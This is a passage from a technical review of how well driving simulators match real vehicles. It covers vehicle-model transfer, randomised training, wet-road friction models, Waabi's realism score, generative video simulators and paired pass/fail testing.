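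On a 1.9 km paved route at up to 40 km/h, the real car was on average 2.9 cm to the side of the virtual car's path and 6.8 cm from its intended position along that path. The largest errors, 18.5 cm to the side and 50 cm along the path, occurred as the car started moving. These figures measure how closely the real car copied the virtual one, and do not include any error in the virtual car's driving.

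*MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to obstacles and off-road sections. Cameras and lidar produce a map of the ground around the real vehicle, and the software shifts that map to the virtual vehicle's viewpoint. Two vehicles drove a total of 17.3 km this way without human intervention, at up to 33.6 km/h, with little or no adaptation to either. Steinecker and colleagues judge that sending the policy's commands straight to the vehicles would be unsafe, because the bicycle model leaves out time delays, friction and other effects.

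The method works only if the real car can do whatever the virtual one does. Steinecker and colleagues therefore limited the virtual vehicle in training to what the real vehicles can do. The 2025 policy could not accelerate or brake harder than 2 m/s², and its reward discouraged fast cornering. This takes far less calibration than fitting twenty parameters, because the developer needs safe limits, not exact values. But the limits also keep the policy away from emergency manoeuvres, where the vehicle model matters most. They expect the alignment to fail if the car starts to drift.

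### Randomised training

Instead of fitting one vehicle model closely, a developer can train on many different ones. This is called domain randomisation. The simulator draws new vehicle parameters $\xi$ for each training run, and the policy has to do well on average:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{\xi}\big[J_{f_\xi}(\pi)\big]$$

The range of $\xi$ should be wide enough to include the real car, but width has a price. Suppose a car responds to steering with $c$ times the expected strength, where $c$ varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the policy cannot observe $c$. To get a response $d$, the single command with the smallest average squared error is

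$$u = d\,\frac{\mathbb E[c]}{\mathbb E[c^2]} \approx 0.92\,d.$$

The policy steers 8% less than would suit the average car, and its typical error is 28% of $d$ before feedback corrects it. If $c$ varies by only a few per cent, the typical error is also only a few per cent of $d$.

*TerraTransfer* (2026) uses this range, 0.5 to 1.5, for four coefficients of the vehicle's response, but includes their values in the policy's observations so that the policy can adjust its commands to each car. Running the policy on a real car therefore requires measuring that car's coefficients, so calibration is still needed.

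*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) compared four strengths of randomisation, applied either to tyre friction alone or to every parameter of a single-track model. Moderate randomisation helped even with a carefully identified model, but strong randomisation of all parameters made the policy worse. The chosen policy used only a slight variation in friction. The paper concludes that randomisation cannot make up for an inaccurate model when the policy has to drive fast.

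Simulation can also mislead a developer about which randomisation to keep. In *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025), policies drove a figure of eight in 100 simulated trials, with tyre parameters varied more widely than in training. The table shows the results when one part of the randomisation was missing.

| Training | Success rate in simulation |
|---|---|
| Full randomisation | 75% |
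| Without random tyre parameters | 73% |
| Without random starting states | 46% |
| Without random disturbances during the drive | 80% |
| Without random trajectories | 73% |

The policy trained without disturbances had the highest success rate in simulation, though its five-point lead in 100 trials could be due to chance. But only the fully randomised policy worked on the real vehicle. The disturbances presumably prepared it for effects that the simulator leaves out, so a test in the same simulator cannot show this benefit.

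Gu and colleagues tested whether more varied training helped policies drive a car they had not trained on. They put patches of ice on the BeamNG track. A policy trained only on asphalt covered 40% of the track on average before losing control, and one also trained on ice covered 83%. The gain is large, though results varied by 15 to 22 points between runs. Giving the policy the surface type made it perform worse.

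Tests of randomised training should hold out vehicles as well as roads. *Ego-Dynamics-Augmented World Model for Autonomous Driving with Zero-Shot Cross-Embodiment Adaptation* (2026) trains on 17 vehicles in CARLA, varying the mass, tyre friction, stiffness and other parameters of each, and reserves a bus and a microcar for testing.

### Adaptation and fine-tuning

A policy can also infer which car it is driving from how the car has responded over the last few seconds. Gu and colleagues point to SPARC, a racing policy that adapts in this way to unfamiliar cars in the video game Gran Turismo. Training it for six million steps took six days because it ran in the game itself. Gu and colleagues' own policies use only the current state, and they suggest that memory may be unnecessary if training is varied enough. Ice is an easy case for that argument, though, because the car's sideways velocity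 and yaw rate reveal a slide immediately. A policy can detect a slightly different steering ratio or a longer delay only by comparing its past commands with what the car did.

Little evidence here supports fine-tuning on real driving. Huang and colleagues froze their policy after training it in simulation, and they list fine-tuning on a small amount of real driving as a possible next step. Collecting more real data than that would take too long. A single car would need two months of non-stop driving to collect the 157 million steps that SceneFactory's policy trained on.

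Real driving may be more useful for correcting the vehicle model than for training the policy directly. Gu and colleagues propose letting the trained policy drive the more detailed car, adding those drives to the data, refitting the model and retraining the policy. The refitted model would be most accurate for the commands the policy uses. They have not yet tested this on their own models.

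## Wet and slippery roads

On a dry road, drivers rarely come near the friction limit. Gentle braking takes 2 or 3 m/s², and dry asphalt allows about 8. Fresh snow, with a friction coefficient of about 0.24, allows only 2.4, so an ordinary stop at a traffic light can use all the available grip. Taking the 135 m curve at 20 m/s requires about 3 m/s², which is easy on a dry road but impossible on fresh snow.

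A car that uses all its grip stops from speed $v$ in a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}.$$

Braking distance is inversely proportional to the friction coefficient $\mu$, so the same error in $\mu$ changes the distance more on a slippery road. If the real coefficient is 0.05 lower than the simulated one, a car braking from 50 km/h needs 0.8 m more to stop than in the simulator on dry asphalt (0.77 instead of 0.82) and 11 m more on snow (0.19 instead of 0.24).

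Reference data are also scarce. *muSync-GS* notes that emergency braking on wet or snowy roads is expensive and potentially dangerous to record, and that ordinary driving datasets rarely include friction or wheel slip. In SceneFactory's calibration, only one of 139 runs crosses different surfaces, the most slippery of which is gravel, with a friction coefficient of 0.60. The fitted car's behaviour on surfaces as slippery as snow is therefore an extrapolation, even relative to its simulated teacher.

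### From water depth to friction

SceneFactory calculates friction from the type of pavement and the depth of water on it. It uses a LuGre model, which treats the rubber touching the road as a set of tiny elastic bristles. The bristles bend as the tyre slips, and their resistance to bending is the friction force. The version that Zhu and colleagues use comes from researchers at Tongji University in Shanghai, who added the effects of pavement texture and water. It follows the average bristle deflection $\bar z$:

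$$\dot{\bar z} = v_r - k\,\bar z, \qquad k = \theta Y_R\left(c\,u + \frac{\sigma_0 |v_r|}{G(v_r)}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ is the speed at which the tread slides over the road, $u$ the speed of the wheel's rim, $k$ the rate at which the bristles relax, $\sigma_0$ their stiffness, and $c$ a constant that depends on the length of the contact patch. The factor $\theta$ describes the pavement's texture, and $Y_R$ is the fraction of the contact patch that still touches the road when water lifts part of it. The function $G$ falls from static friction to the lower sliding friction as $v_r$ grows, and it falls sooner when there is more water.

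The program runs this equation until $\bar z$ stops changing. Setting the derivative to zero and substituting the result into the model's friction formula gives

$$\mu = \max(\theta Y_R - Y_F,\,0)\;\frac{G(v_r)}{1 + c\,u\,G(v_r)/(\sigma_0 v_r)},$$

where $Y_F$ is the fraction of the wheel's load that water pressure carries. When the first factor reaches zero, the tyre floats on the water. This is full hydroplaning.

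Zhu and colleagues evaluate the model at 50 km/h and 15% tyre slip, and replace any result below 0.001 with 0.001. The table shows their coefficients, along with stopping distances from 50 km/h for ordinary asphalt, which are calculated from the formula above.

| Water depth | Asphalt concrete | Stone mastic asphalt | Open-graded asphalt, made to drain | Stopping distance, asphalt concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
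| Dry | 1.105 | 1.204 | 1.337 | 8.9 m |
| 0.3 mm | 0.959 | 1.046 | 1.162 | 10.3 m |
| 0.5 mm | 0.859 | 0.937 | 1.041 | 11.4 m |
| 1 mm | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 9.8 km |
| 2 mm | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 9.8 km |

A car on 1 mm of water would take 24 minutes to stop. In Zhu and colleagues' plot, all grip disappears at a depth of about 0.85 mm, even on the pavement designed to drain. The function $G$ never falls below sliding friction, so the first factor must have dropped to zero. Each simulated world also uses the coefficient calculated for 50 km/h at all car speeds, although hydroplaning depends strongly on speed.

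### Measured friction on wet roads

Tyre regulations provide a direct check, because the standard wet-grip test uses about the water depth at which SceneFactory's grip vanishes. For car tyres, the EU's *Testing method for measuring the wet grip index (G) of C1 tyres* (2012) requires 1.0 ± 0.5 mm of water, measured from the peaks of the pavement. On that surface, a standard reference tyre must reach a friction coefficient of 0.6 to 0.8 at 65 km/h, according to *Tires R117 Regulation* (2015), a presentation by the French vehicle-testing company UTAC. At those values, a car stops from 50 km/h in 12 to 16 m, so SceneFactory's stopping distance of 9.8 km is at least 600 times too long.

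SceneFactory's tyres also lose grip at far lower speeds than the group whose model it uses has calculated. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Hydroplaning Risk on Wet Pavement*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) fitted the same model to measurements from a friction-testing trailer and calculated the lowest speed at which a tyre floats. They combined the model with laser scans of three roads and a simulation of how rain flows over them. In a storm of 3 mm per minute, the lowest hydroplaning speed anywhere on an ordinary road was 93 km/h. On a badly rutted road, where water was up to 22.8 mm deep, it was 70 km/h. SceneFactory's tyres float at 50 km/h on a film less than a twentieth as deep.

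SceneFactory uses different fitted constants from theirs, which may explain the discrepancy, or its program may contain an error. The LuGre approach can match measurements. *Modeling and Validation of the Tire Friction on Wet Road* (2024) fitted a model of this kind to tests of a 285/70R19.5 tyre on dry and wet surfaces, and the model reproduced the measured friction at the different water depths. A steep fall in friction within the first millimetre of water is also realistic. Laboratory tests in *Effect of thin water film on tire/road friction* found a critical water depth for each pavement, beyond which friction collapses from its dry level to its wet level. A car can still brake at the wet level.

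*muSync-GS* replaced the bristle model with a simpler curve. Friction starts at 0.82 on a dry road and falls exponentially towards 0.34 on a flooded one:

$$\mu = 0.34 + 0.48\,e^{-h/0.3}$$

The depth $h$ is in millimetres and includes the water between the stones of the pavement. The next table compares the two models' stopping distances from 50 km/h on ordinary asphalt.

| Water depth | SceneFactory | Stopping distance | *muSync-GS* | Stopping distance |
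|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1.105 | 8.9 m | 0.82 | 12.0 m |
| 0.5 mm | 0.859 | 11.4 m | 0.43 | 22.8 m |
| 1 mm | 0.001 | 9.8 km | 0.36 | 27.5 m |
| 2 mm | 0.001 | 9.8 km | 0.34 | 28.9 m |

SceneFactory's road with 0.5 mm of water has more grip than the dry road in *muSync-GS*. The newer curve is much more plausible in deeper water, though at 1 mm it gives only about half the grip of the reference tyre on the test track. A worn tyre on smooth asphalt might well have that little grip.

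The newer values are also assumptions. At a rainfall of 50 mm per hour, the simulated car stops from 60 km/h in 46.7 m, and this distance ranges from 43.2 to 50.5 m when the road parameters vary within plausible bounds. Almost all of the variation comes from the assumed friction of a flooded road. In heavy snow, the stopping distance depends entirely on the assumed friction of snow. The developers call this a sensitivity analysis and say it doesn't validate the model against measured friction. The held-out check against CarSim could not validate the friction values either, because both programs received the same coefficient. Their agreement shows that the simplified car brakes like CarSim's car on a road with that coefficient, but not that a real wet road has it.

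### Whether the friction reached the wheels

The SceneFactory paper contradicts itself on what the weather changes. According to one appendix, all worlds share a single ground surface, and differences in friction currently reach the policy only through its observations. In that case, the policy observes a wet road while its tyres grip as before. According to another appendix and the section on the simulator's limitations, the program writes each world's friction coefficient into the wheel material. The physics engine then uses the lower of the wheel's and the ground's friction.

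On the road with a friction coefficient of 0.001, a policy that had never trained on wet roads reached 8% of its goals instead of 78%. Its weather input stayed fixed at "dry", so only a physical change could have caused the drop. The wheels must therefore have lost grip in this test, but the test does not show whether they also did in the wet worlds used for training.

Even if they did, moderate rain would have changed little. The ground's friction coefficient is at most 1.0, so the dry value of 1.105 never applies. By the earlier estimate, the car's brakes produce a deceleration of 6.2 m/s², while the moderately wet road's coefficient of 0.859 allows 8.4 m/s². A car braking in a straight line from 50 km/h would need about 16 m to stop on either the dry or the moderately wet road. It would reach the friction limit only when cornering hard, or when cornering and braking together.

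On more slippery roads the student car has the opposite problem, because the sideways damping that stands in for tyre slip acts directly on the chassis and its formula does not include friction. On ice, the simulated car would still resist sliding sideways with more force than real tyres could supply. The size of this error is unknown because the damping coefficient is unpublished.

### Telling the policy about the weather

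Zhu and colleagues trained a friction-aware policy with wet roads in 10% of its training worlds and gave it four numbers describing the water depth and pavement. They compared it with a friction-blind policy trained only on dry asphalt. Both policies drove the same 624 cars in the 64 test scenes of the vehicle-model cross-test.

| Road | Policy | Reached the goal | Collided | Mean peak DRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
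| Dry ($\mu$ = 1.1) | Friction-aware | 77.2% | 5.1% | 37.1 m/s² |
| | Friction-blind | 77.9% | 6.3% | 50.2 m/s² |
| Moderately wet ($\mu$ = 0.86) | Friction-aware | 77.9% | 5.9% | 27.8 m/s² |
| | Friction-blind | 78.0% | 6.3% | 58.7 m/s² |
| "Hard rain" ($\mu$ = 0.001) | Friction-aware | 8.2% | 0.6% | 0.93 m/s² |
| | Friction-blind | 8.0% | 1.0% | 0.99 m/s² |

The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the braking a car would need to avoid hitting a vehicle it is closing in on.

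In "hard rain", the cars barely move. If a car starts from rest, two driven wheels with a friction coefficient of 0.001 can push it only about 6 m in the 50 seconds of a test. With the 3 m allowance around each goal, the 8% that succeeded were probably those whose goals were less than about 9 m away. The collision rate and DRAC are also low because the cars barely move. No policy could have done better, so this test doesn't show how well either policy handles rain.

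On the other two roads, success rates are nearly equal, which Zhu and colleagues report as a negative result. They suggest that the policy was trained in too few wet worlds to learn from them. A simpler explanation is that this car hardly needs to be driven differently on a road with a coefficient of 0.86.

On the moderately wet road, the friction-aware policy's mean peak DRAC is less than half that of the friction-blind policy, which the paper interprets as a sign of gentler braking. But the friction-aware policy's value was already 26% lower on the dry road. The friction-blind policy's value rose by 17% on the wet road, even though it received the same weather input on both roads and its car could brake equally hard. Some of these differences are therefore probably noise, and it is impossible to tell how much with only one training run per policy.

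The two policies may not have had the same amount of training either. The paper reports about 314 million steps for both, but it lists the friction-blind policy as checkpoint 300 in one passage and checkpoint 600 in a table caption. Each round of training collects 256 × 16 × 128 = 524,288 steps, so checkpoint 300 would have had only 157 million.

### What the deceleration measure shows

For a closing speed $v_r$ and a gap $d$ to the other vehicle,

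$$\text{DRAC} = \frac{v_r^2}{2d}.$$

Zhu and colleagues cite 3.4 m/s² as the usual threshold for danger on highways. The mean peaks they report are 8 to 17 times as high, and all exceed the 8 to 10 m/s² that tyres can deliver on these roads. Taken literally, these values would mean that the average car reaches a point where a crash is unavoidable, yet only about 6% of cars collide.

The extreme values come from small gaps. A car closing at 5 m/s on another car 10 m away has a DRAC of 1.25 m/s². This rises to 62.5 m/s² at a gap of 0.2 m and to more than 500 m/s² at 2.4 cm. In slow, dense traffic, cars often come this close without touching, for example when one turns away at the last moment. Just before any collision, the gap approaches zero and DRAC grows without limit. The tests also let cars keep driving after a collision, which may add more extreme values.

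An average of such peaks depends heavily on a few cars. If 10 of the 624 cars had each peaked 530 m/s² higher, the mean would rise by 8.5 m/s², as much as the friction-blind policy's figure rose between the dry and the wet road.

The measure also describes the braking a car would need rather than the braking it does, so a lower value is weak evidence for gentler braking. It could also come from larger gaps, lower speeds or a different path. The recorded decelerations would show directly whether cars braked more gently. A more useful DRAC figure would be the share of cars whose value exceeds the maximum possible deceleration, which is $\mu g$, or 6.2 m/s² where the brakes are the limit. Each car would then count once, however small its gap became.

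### Tests on real slippery roads

Zhu and colleagues call the friction module configurable and physically motivated, but say that nobody has validated it against measured braking or cornering forces. Other recent work on slippery roads doesn't settle the question either. DynLimit's friction tasks and Gu and colleagues' ice patches exist only in simulation, and the real-car check in *muSync-GS* covers only how far an Audi's nose dips under braking. The small race car with a slippery film on its tyres was physically tested at low grip, but at a much smaller scale and without water.

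A basic check would not be difficult, because the tyre regulation already describes the procedure. Testers water a track for at least half an hour, drive a car onto it, brake, and record the distance $s$ between two speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$. The average coefficient that the car achieves is

$$\bar\mu = \frac{v_1^2 - v_2^2}{2gs}.$$

Repeating the same stop in the simulator would show whether its friction and brakes together give the right stopping distance, but it would not test cornering or patchy roads. SceneFactory uses one friction coefficient for every wheel in a world, so it cannot simulate a car with its left wheels in a puddle. That is the main danger on the rutted road that Zhao and colleagues studied. They assumed that traffic under an 80 km/h limit averages 75.3 km/h with a spread of 5.7 km/h. If so, about four in five cars would be going fast enough to hydroplane at the worst point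 in the ruts, although more than half of the road's surface was in the lowest risk class.

Driverless cars have also had trouble with flooding, which a friction coefficient does not describe. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several Waymo cars caused traffic jams on 18 November because they could not get through flooded streets. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* adds that one car blocked the flooded junction of Oak and Cole Streets and another was disabled elsewhere in the city. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused service around 11 a.m.

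The reports describe these cars getting stuck but do not mention skidding. To reproduce such an event, a simulator would need water of varying depth, sensors that can misjudge that depth, and a car that water can disable. SceneFactory flattens every road to a single height, so its roads have no dips where water could collect.

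## Comparing simulated drives with real ones

The most direct check on a simulator is a paired test, in which developers record a real drive, recreate the situation in simulation, let the same version of the driving software drive through it, and compare the two trajectories. *Simulator realism* (2025) describes how Urtasun's self-driving truck company, Waabi, runs this test. The recording supplies the starting point, including the road, the weather and the other road users. The simulator then runs in closed loop for a few tens of seconds, with the other road users reacting to the simulated truck.

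Other researchers compare overall statistics instead. *REARL* (2026) scores a highway simulator partly by the Hellinger distance between its distribution of speeds and that of real traffic. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of real and simulated values that fall in range $i$, the distance is

$$H = \sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2},$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) does something similar for 1,715 vehicles surrounding the car under test, comparing their time to collision, strongest acceleration and relative speed with recorded values.

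Statistics of this kind suit simulated traffic, because two human drivers may respond differently to the same gap and a simulator only has to produce the right mixture of responses. The car under test runs the same software in simulation and on the road, so a tester can ask for the same response in each situation, which matching totals do not show. Suppose the real truck brakes hard in 5 of 100 situations and the simulated truck also brakes hard in 5. The Hellinger distance between the two sets of outcomes is zero, even if the two trucks never brake hard in the same situation. The simulator would then have reproduced none of the five real events and added five that did not happen on the road. Urtasun gives the example of a simulated truck that brakes for pedestrians who are not there, while the real one brakes for pieces of tyre on a highway.

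### Waabi's 99.7%

In March 2025, Waabi announced that its simulator, Waabi World, had reached 99.7% on the following measure:

$$\text{Realism score} = (1 - \text{average relative distance}) \times 100$$

Waabi still advertises the figure on its website. Urtasun did not specify in her announcement what the distance is relative to, but she explained it in TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*. When a truck travelling at 30 m/s advances 30 m, she said, the simulator predicts where everything will be to within 10 cm. Ten centimetres is 0.33% of 30 m, so the error is measured relative to the distance travelled.

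Each comparison lasts about 20 seconds, according to the same article. At 30 m/s that is 600 m of road, and 0.3% of 600 m is 1.8 m. The next table converts the scores of Waabi's five published examples in the same way, assuming 600 m for each, which is probably too long for the exit ramp.

| Manoeuvre | Score | Equivalent distance over 600 m |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes to give space to a vehicle on the shoulder, then returning | 99.8% | 1.2 m |
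| Letting other vehicles merge | 99.7% | 1.8 m |
| Changing lanes to take an exit ramp | 99.3% | 4.2 m |
| Changing lanes to make room for merging traffic | 99.3% | 4.2 m |
| Passing a slow truck and returning to the lane | 99.0% | 6.0 m |

The five examples average 99.4%, so their relative error is almost twice that of the full set. The full set probably includes many easier stretches where the truck stays in its lane.

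How much a 1.8 m error matters depends on its direction. The truck covers that distance along the road in 0.06 seconds, but a sideways error of that size would put it well into the next lane, because a truck about 2.6 m wide has half a metre to spare on each side of a 3.7 m lane. Most of the error is probably along the road, since the software steers back towards the lane centre in both versions, but Waabi has not published the two components separately.

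The average can also hide a missed event. Suppose the real truck brakes at 4 m/s² for one second, starting three seconds before the end of a 20-second comparison, and the simulated truck does not brake. The two finish 10 m apart, but the average gap over the 20 seconds is only about 0.6 m, or 0.1% of the distance, so the score is 99.9%.

Urtasun argues for simulation on the grounds that serious accidents are rare. By her figures, human drivers have a life-threatening accident about once in 10 million miles and a fatal one about once in 100 million. A truck covers at most 100,000 miles a year, so a fleet of 1,000 would need a year to encounter one fatal accident. She told Tech Brew (2025) that if the software drives the same way in simulation and on the road across very many situations, the company has proved that the two do not differ.

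The weakness of a paired test is that it needs a real drive to compare with, and real drives rarely contain the emergencies for which Waabi wants the simulator. Waabi has run many thousands of comparisons, some of them with hard braking. Ten thousand comparisons of 600 m each would cover about 3,700 miles. At one life-threatening accident per 10 million miles, the chance that a random sample of that size includes one is about 1 in 2,700. The 99.7% figure therefore mostly describes ordinary highway driving, where tyres work far below their limit and a simple vehicle model does well. Using it in a safety argument means extending it to emergency stops and swerves, where vehicle models are least accurate.

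Urtasun calls the score irrefutable evidence that the simulator reproduces real driving. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the driverless-car company Wayve, told TTNews that a 99.7% match is a strong result but that its significance is unclear without technical details. Waabi chose a harder test than comparing distributions and published a number when its competitors did not, but outsiders can't check it without knowing the distribution of errors, how Waabi selected the situations and the results for the hardest ones.

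### Simulators that generate the scene

Some newer simulators have no explicit vehicle model. A neural network trained on video generates the next images from the earlier ones and a description of what the car is doing. The car's motion is defined only by the images, and engineers have no cornering stiffness or friction coefficient to calibrate.

Waymo (2026) describes its generative simulator, the Waymo World Model, which is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and produces both camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather with a text prompt, rearrange the road and traffic, or supply different driving inputs to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Waymo says the model stays realistic on routes that differ from the recorded drive, whereas simulators that only reconstruct recorded scenes do not.

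In its announcement, Waymo calls the simulations hyper-realistic but reports no paired test and no measure of how closely the simulated car's motion matches a real one's. It also doesn't say whether a separate vehicle model calculates the motion before the network generates the scene. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, Waymo says that internal benchmarks show the "highest level of realism to date". It also cites its safety record over 127 million miles without a human driver, with a tenth as many serious crashes as human drivers have. That record is good evidence about the cars, but only indirect evidence about the simulator. One of Waymo's example scenes is a flooded suburban street, but a convincing image of a flood doesn't show that the simulator can predict how a car would move through it.

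Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that companies are testing too little to know whether such models are good enough. She objects most strongly to using simulated data both to build a model and to validate it. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University asked where the ground truth is when one AI system tests another. Waabi's paired tests answer his question for the situations they cover, because they use a real truck as the reference.

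#### Scoring the motion in a generated video

The *VehDyn* benchmark measures how well 12 video generators reproduce a car's motion. Each five-second video shows a car braking hard or changing lanes, as if filmed by a camera fixed rigidly to the car, 8.5 m behind it. A program estimates the camera's path from how the image shifts between frames. Because the camera moves with the car's body, that path also gives the car's position, heading, pitch and roll. The camera's known height of 2.5 m sets the scale for distances.

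The benchmark compares the recovered motion with the known motion at three levels, each worth up to one point. Trajectory alignment covers position. Kinematic consistency covers speed and the angles of the body. Dynamic consistency covers the physics. Part of its score is the share of frames in which the acceleration stays within the friction limit, with a tolerance of 0.5 m/s². The rest depends on whether the motion changes in the right direction and by the right amount when the speed, the friction or the type of car changes.

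| | Reference video | DrivingWorld | LTX-Video 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory alignment | 0.984 | 0.931 | 0.945 |
| Kinematic consistency | 0.847 | 0.853 | 0.845 |
| Dynamic consistency | 0.784 | 0.718 | 0.599 |
| Total | 2.616 | 2.502 | 2.389 |

DrivingWorld, the best generator overall, has a kinematic score 0.006 higher than the reference, but this does not mean that its cars move more realistically than real ones. The reference is also simulated, with CARLA drawing the images and CarSim computing the motion. Because that motion is known exactly, the reference would score 1 if the program could recover motion perfectly. It falls short by 0.153 because of the program's own measurement error, which is so much larger than DrivingWorld's lead that the lead is not meaningful.

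The measurement error is largest for the body angles. Ten of the 12 generators had a smaller pitch error than the reference video, and 11 had a smaller yaw error. The program's typical pitch error on the reference video is 2.5 degrees, about twice the standard deviation of the peak nose dip between braking runs (1.2 degrees). LTX-Video 2.5 had the smallest pitch error, at 2.1 degrees, although its car did not reproduce the brief nose dip in the sample braking video. With so much noise, a car that hardly pitches can score better than one that pitches correctly. The kinematic scores are therefore weak evidence of which of the best generators produces the most realistic car motion.

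The dynamic scores separate the generators better, but the noise affects them too. The reference stays within the friction limit in only 90% of frames, although CarSim's tyres cannot exceed it. DrivingWorld comes closest to the reference, with 92% of its dynamic score, but it has the advantage of receiving the car's position and heading at every step, while LTX-Video receives only the first image and a caption. To use DrivingWorld as a simulator, a developer would still need a vehicle model to turn steering and braking into positions and headings.

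Visual quality is a weak guide to motion quality. The rankings on the two correlate at only 0.39, and DrivingWorld ranked ninth of the 12 on visual quality.

### Finding the source of a difference

A trajectory error alone is not enough to identify its cause. Urtasun lists several possible causes in Waabi's tests, including other road users' behaviour, the simulated sensor data, the computer's delay, and approximations in the vehicle model, such as poorly modelled gear shifts. Their effects can add up or cancel out.

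Suppose a real truck starts braking 0.3 seconds after a hazard appears and slows at 5 m/s², while a simulated truck reacts after 0.1 seconds but has brakes that are 6% too weak. From 30 m/s, both need about 99 m to stop because the two errors nearly cancel, so comparing their stopping distances would show a close match. From 15 m/s, the real truck needs 27 m and the simulated one about 25 m. Correcting only the simulated truck's brakes would make the match at 30 m/s worse.

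To separate the causes of the gap, researchers change one part of the test at a time. *RealEngine* (2025) gives planning networks real sensor recordings, then replaces the camera images, the lidar data or both with simulated versions. The planning score changes by only about 1%, but in that test the plan never affects the next image, so small errors cannot build up. *Cam2Sim* (2026) lets the software drive. It never completed the scenario in an ordinary simulator, but it completed every run with camera images reconstructed from the real place. R-CARLA's laps with an exact position supplied also change one part of the test.

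*Sim-to-real transfer and reality gap modeling in model predictive control* (2023), from the European Commission's research centre, studies how a car plans and follows a path. The researchers developed a controller in CARLA, tested it in real traffic and in equivalent simulated scenarios, and compared the results with two correlation measures. These measures can miss errors in a vehicle model. The Pearson coefficient is 1 whenever one signal is a fixed positive multiple of the other, so a simulated car that turned at exactly half the real yaw rate in every bend would score perfectly. The other measure, the maximum normalised cross-correlation, shifts one signal in time until it fits best, so a simulator that left out the real car's steering delay would not score lower for it.

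#### A small car tested four ways

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) separates the sources of the gap most thoroughly. It compares real drives of a small indoor car around obstacles with three substitutes. The first is pure simulation. In the second, called vehicle-in-the-loop, the real car moves but the software receives simulated sensor data. In the third, called mixed reality, the real car uses its real sensors, and a program inserts simulated objects into their data.

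They also gave a car and its simulated copy identical commands, which tests the vehicle model alone. In left turns the real car's radius was 1.79 m, and the simulated car's was 45% smaller. In right turns the simulated radius was only 14% smaller than the real one. They suspect that the simulated car's settings were derived from right turns. Their straight-line results are hard to interpret, because the simulated car reportedly covered 30% more distance in the same three seconds at a 70% lower average speed.

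Despite its large steering error, the vehicle model was not the main problem when the car drove itself. One of the two driving systems finds obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path around them. On the harder of two obstacle courses, its simulated and real paths were 1.37 m apart by the Fréchet distance, which is the largest gap between two paths when their points are matched in order as closely as possible. When the researchers bypassed the sensor and supplied the exact obstacle positions in both worlds, the distance fell to 0.25 m. Part of the drop probably comes from the real runs that had failed, because they ended early and left only part of a path to compare.

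Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco conclude that perception matters more than vehicle motion. This is convincing for their setup, but the car drove indoors at less than 1 m/s, far from any friction limit, and the planner's feedback corrected much of the steering error. Vehicle motion could matter more at highway speed or on ice.

### False confidence and false alarms

The same experiment includes both kinds of wrong result a simulator can give. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call them false confidence and false alarms in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. False confidence means the software passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a false alarm is the reverse. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or a lane departure. The end-to-end system is a neural network that steers directly from camera images, and the modular system is the one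 with the depth sensor.

| System and course | Real car | Pure simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
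| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

On the hard course, pure simulation wrongly indicated that the end-to-end system would fail and the modular one would succeed. A developer relying on those results would have picked the system that crashes. The overall failure rates were fairly similar, at 7 of 29 runs (24%) for the real car and 5 of 29 (17%) for the simulated one, but none of the simulated failures occurred in a situation where the real car failed. Mixed reality reproduced the real failure counts exactly, though with only three to eight runs per situation.

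A vehicle model can cause false alarms or false confidence. If a simulated car brakes more weakly than the real one, as SceneFactory's probably does on dry asphalt, emergency stops will produce false alarms, which waste engineers' time on faults that exist only in the simulator. If the simulated car has too much grip, the software can pass a test on a bend where the real car would leave the road, and this false confidence can let a dangerous fault go undetected into real cars.

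Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the full table of paired verdicts, with separate rates for the two errors:

$$P(\text{real car fails} \mid \text{simulated car passes}), \qquad P(\text{real car passes} \mid \text{simulated car fails})$$

A single agreement rate can hide missed failures. If the software fails in 10 of 1,000 real situations but passes all 1,000 in simulation, the verdicts agree 99% of the time, yet the simulator has missed every failure. Developers can reduce false confidence by setting a stricter pass criterion in simulation than on the road, such as a metre of clearance instead of no contact, though this produces more false alarms. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues also ask for separate results for cases near the boundary between pass and fail, where a small error in braking or steering is most likely to change the verdict.

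### What researchers have measured

Their proposal comes from a survey that searched 4,195 publications and found 235 peer-reviewed studies since 2018 that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulated and real tests of driving systems. Of these, 179 (76%) try to reduce it. Vehicle motion gets much less attention than cameras and other sensors.

| What the study did | Studies, out of 235 |
|---|---|
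| Dealt with perception only | 84 |
| Dealt with actuation only (steering, brakes, throttle and the car's motion) | 21 |
| Dealt with actuation together with other aspects | 19 |
| Reported a measure of vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration or yaw | 37 |
| Calibrated a vehicle model or controller to reduce the gap | 5 |
| Compared with a reference that included real actuation | 64 |
| Compared with a reference without actuation, or with no reference | 147 |

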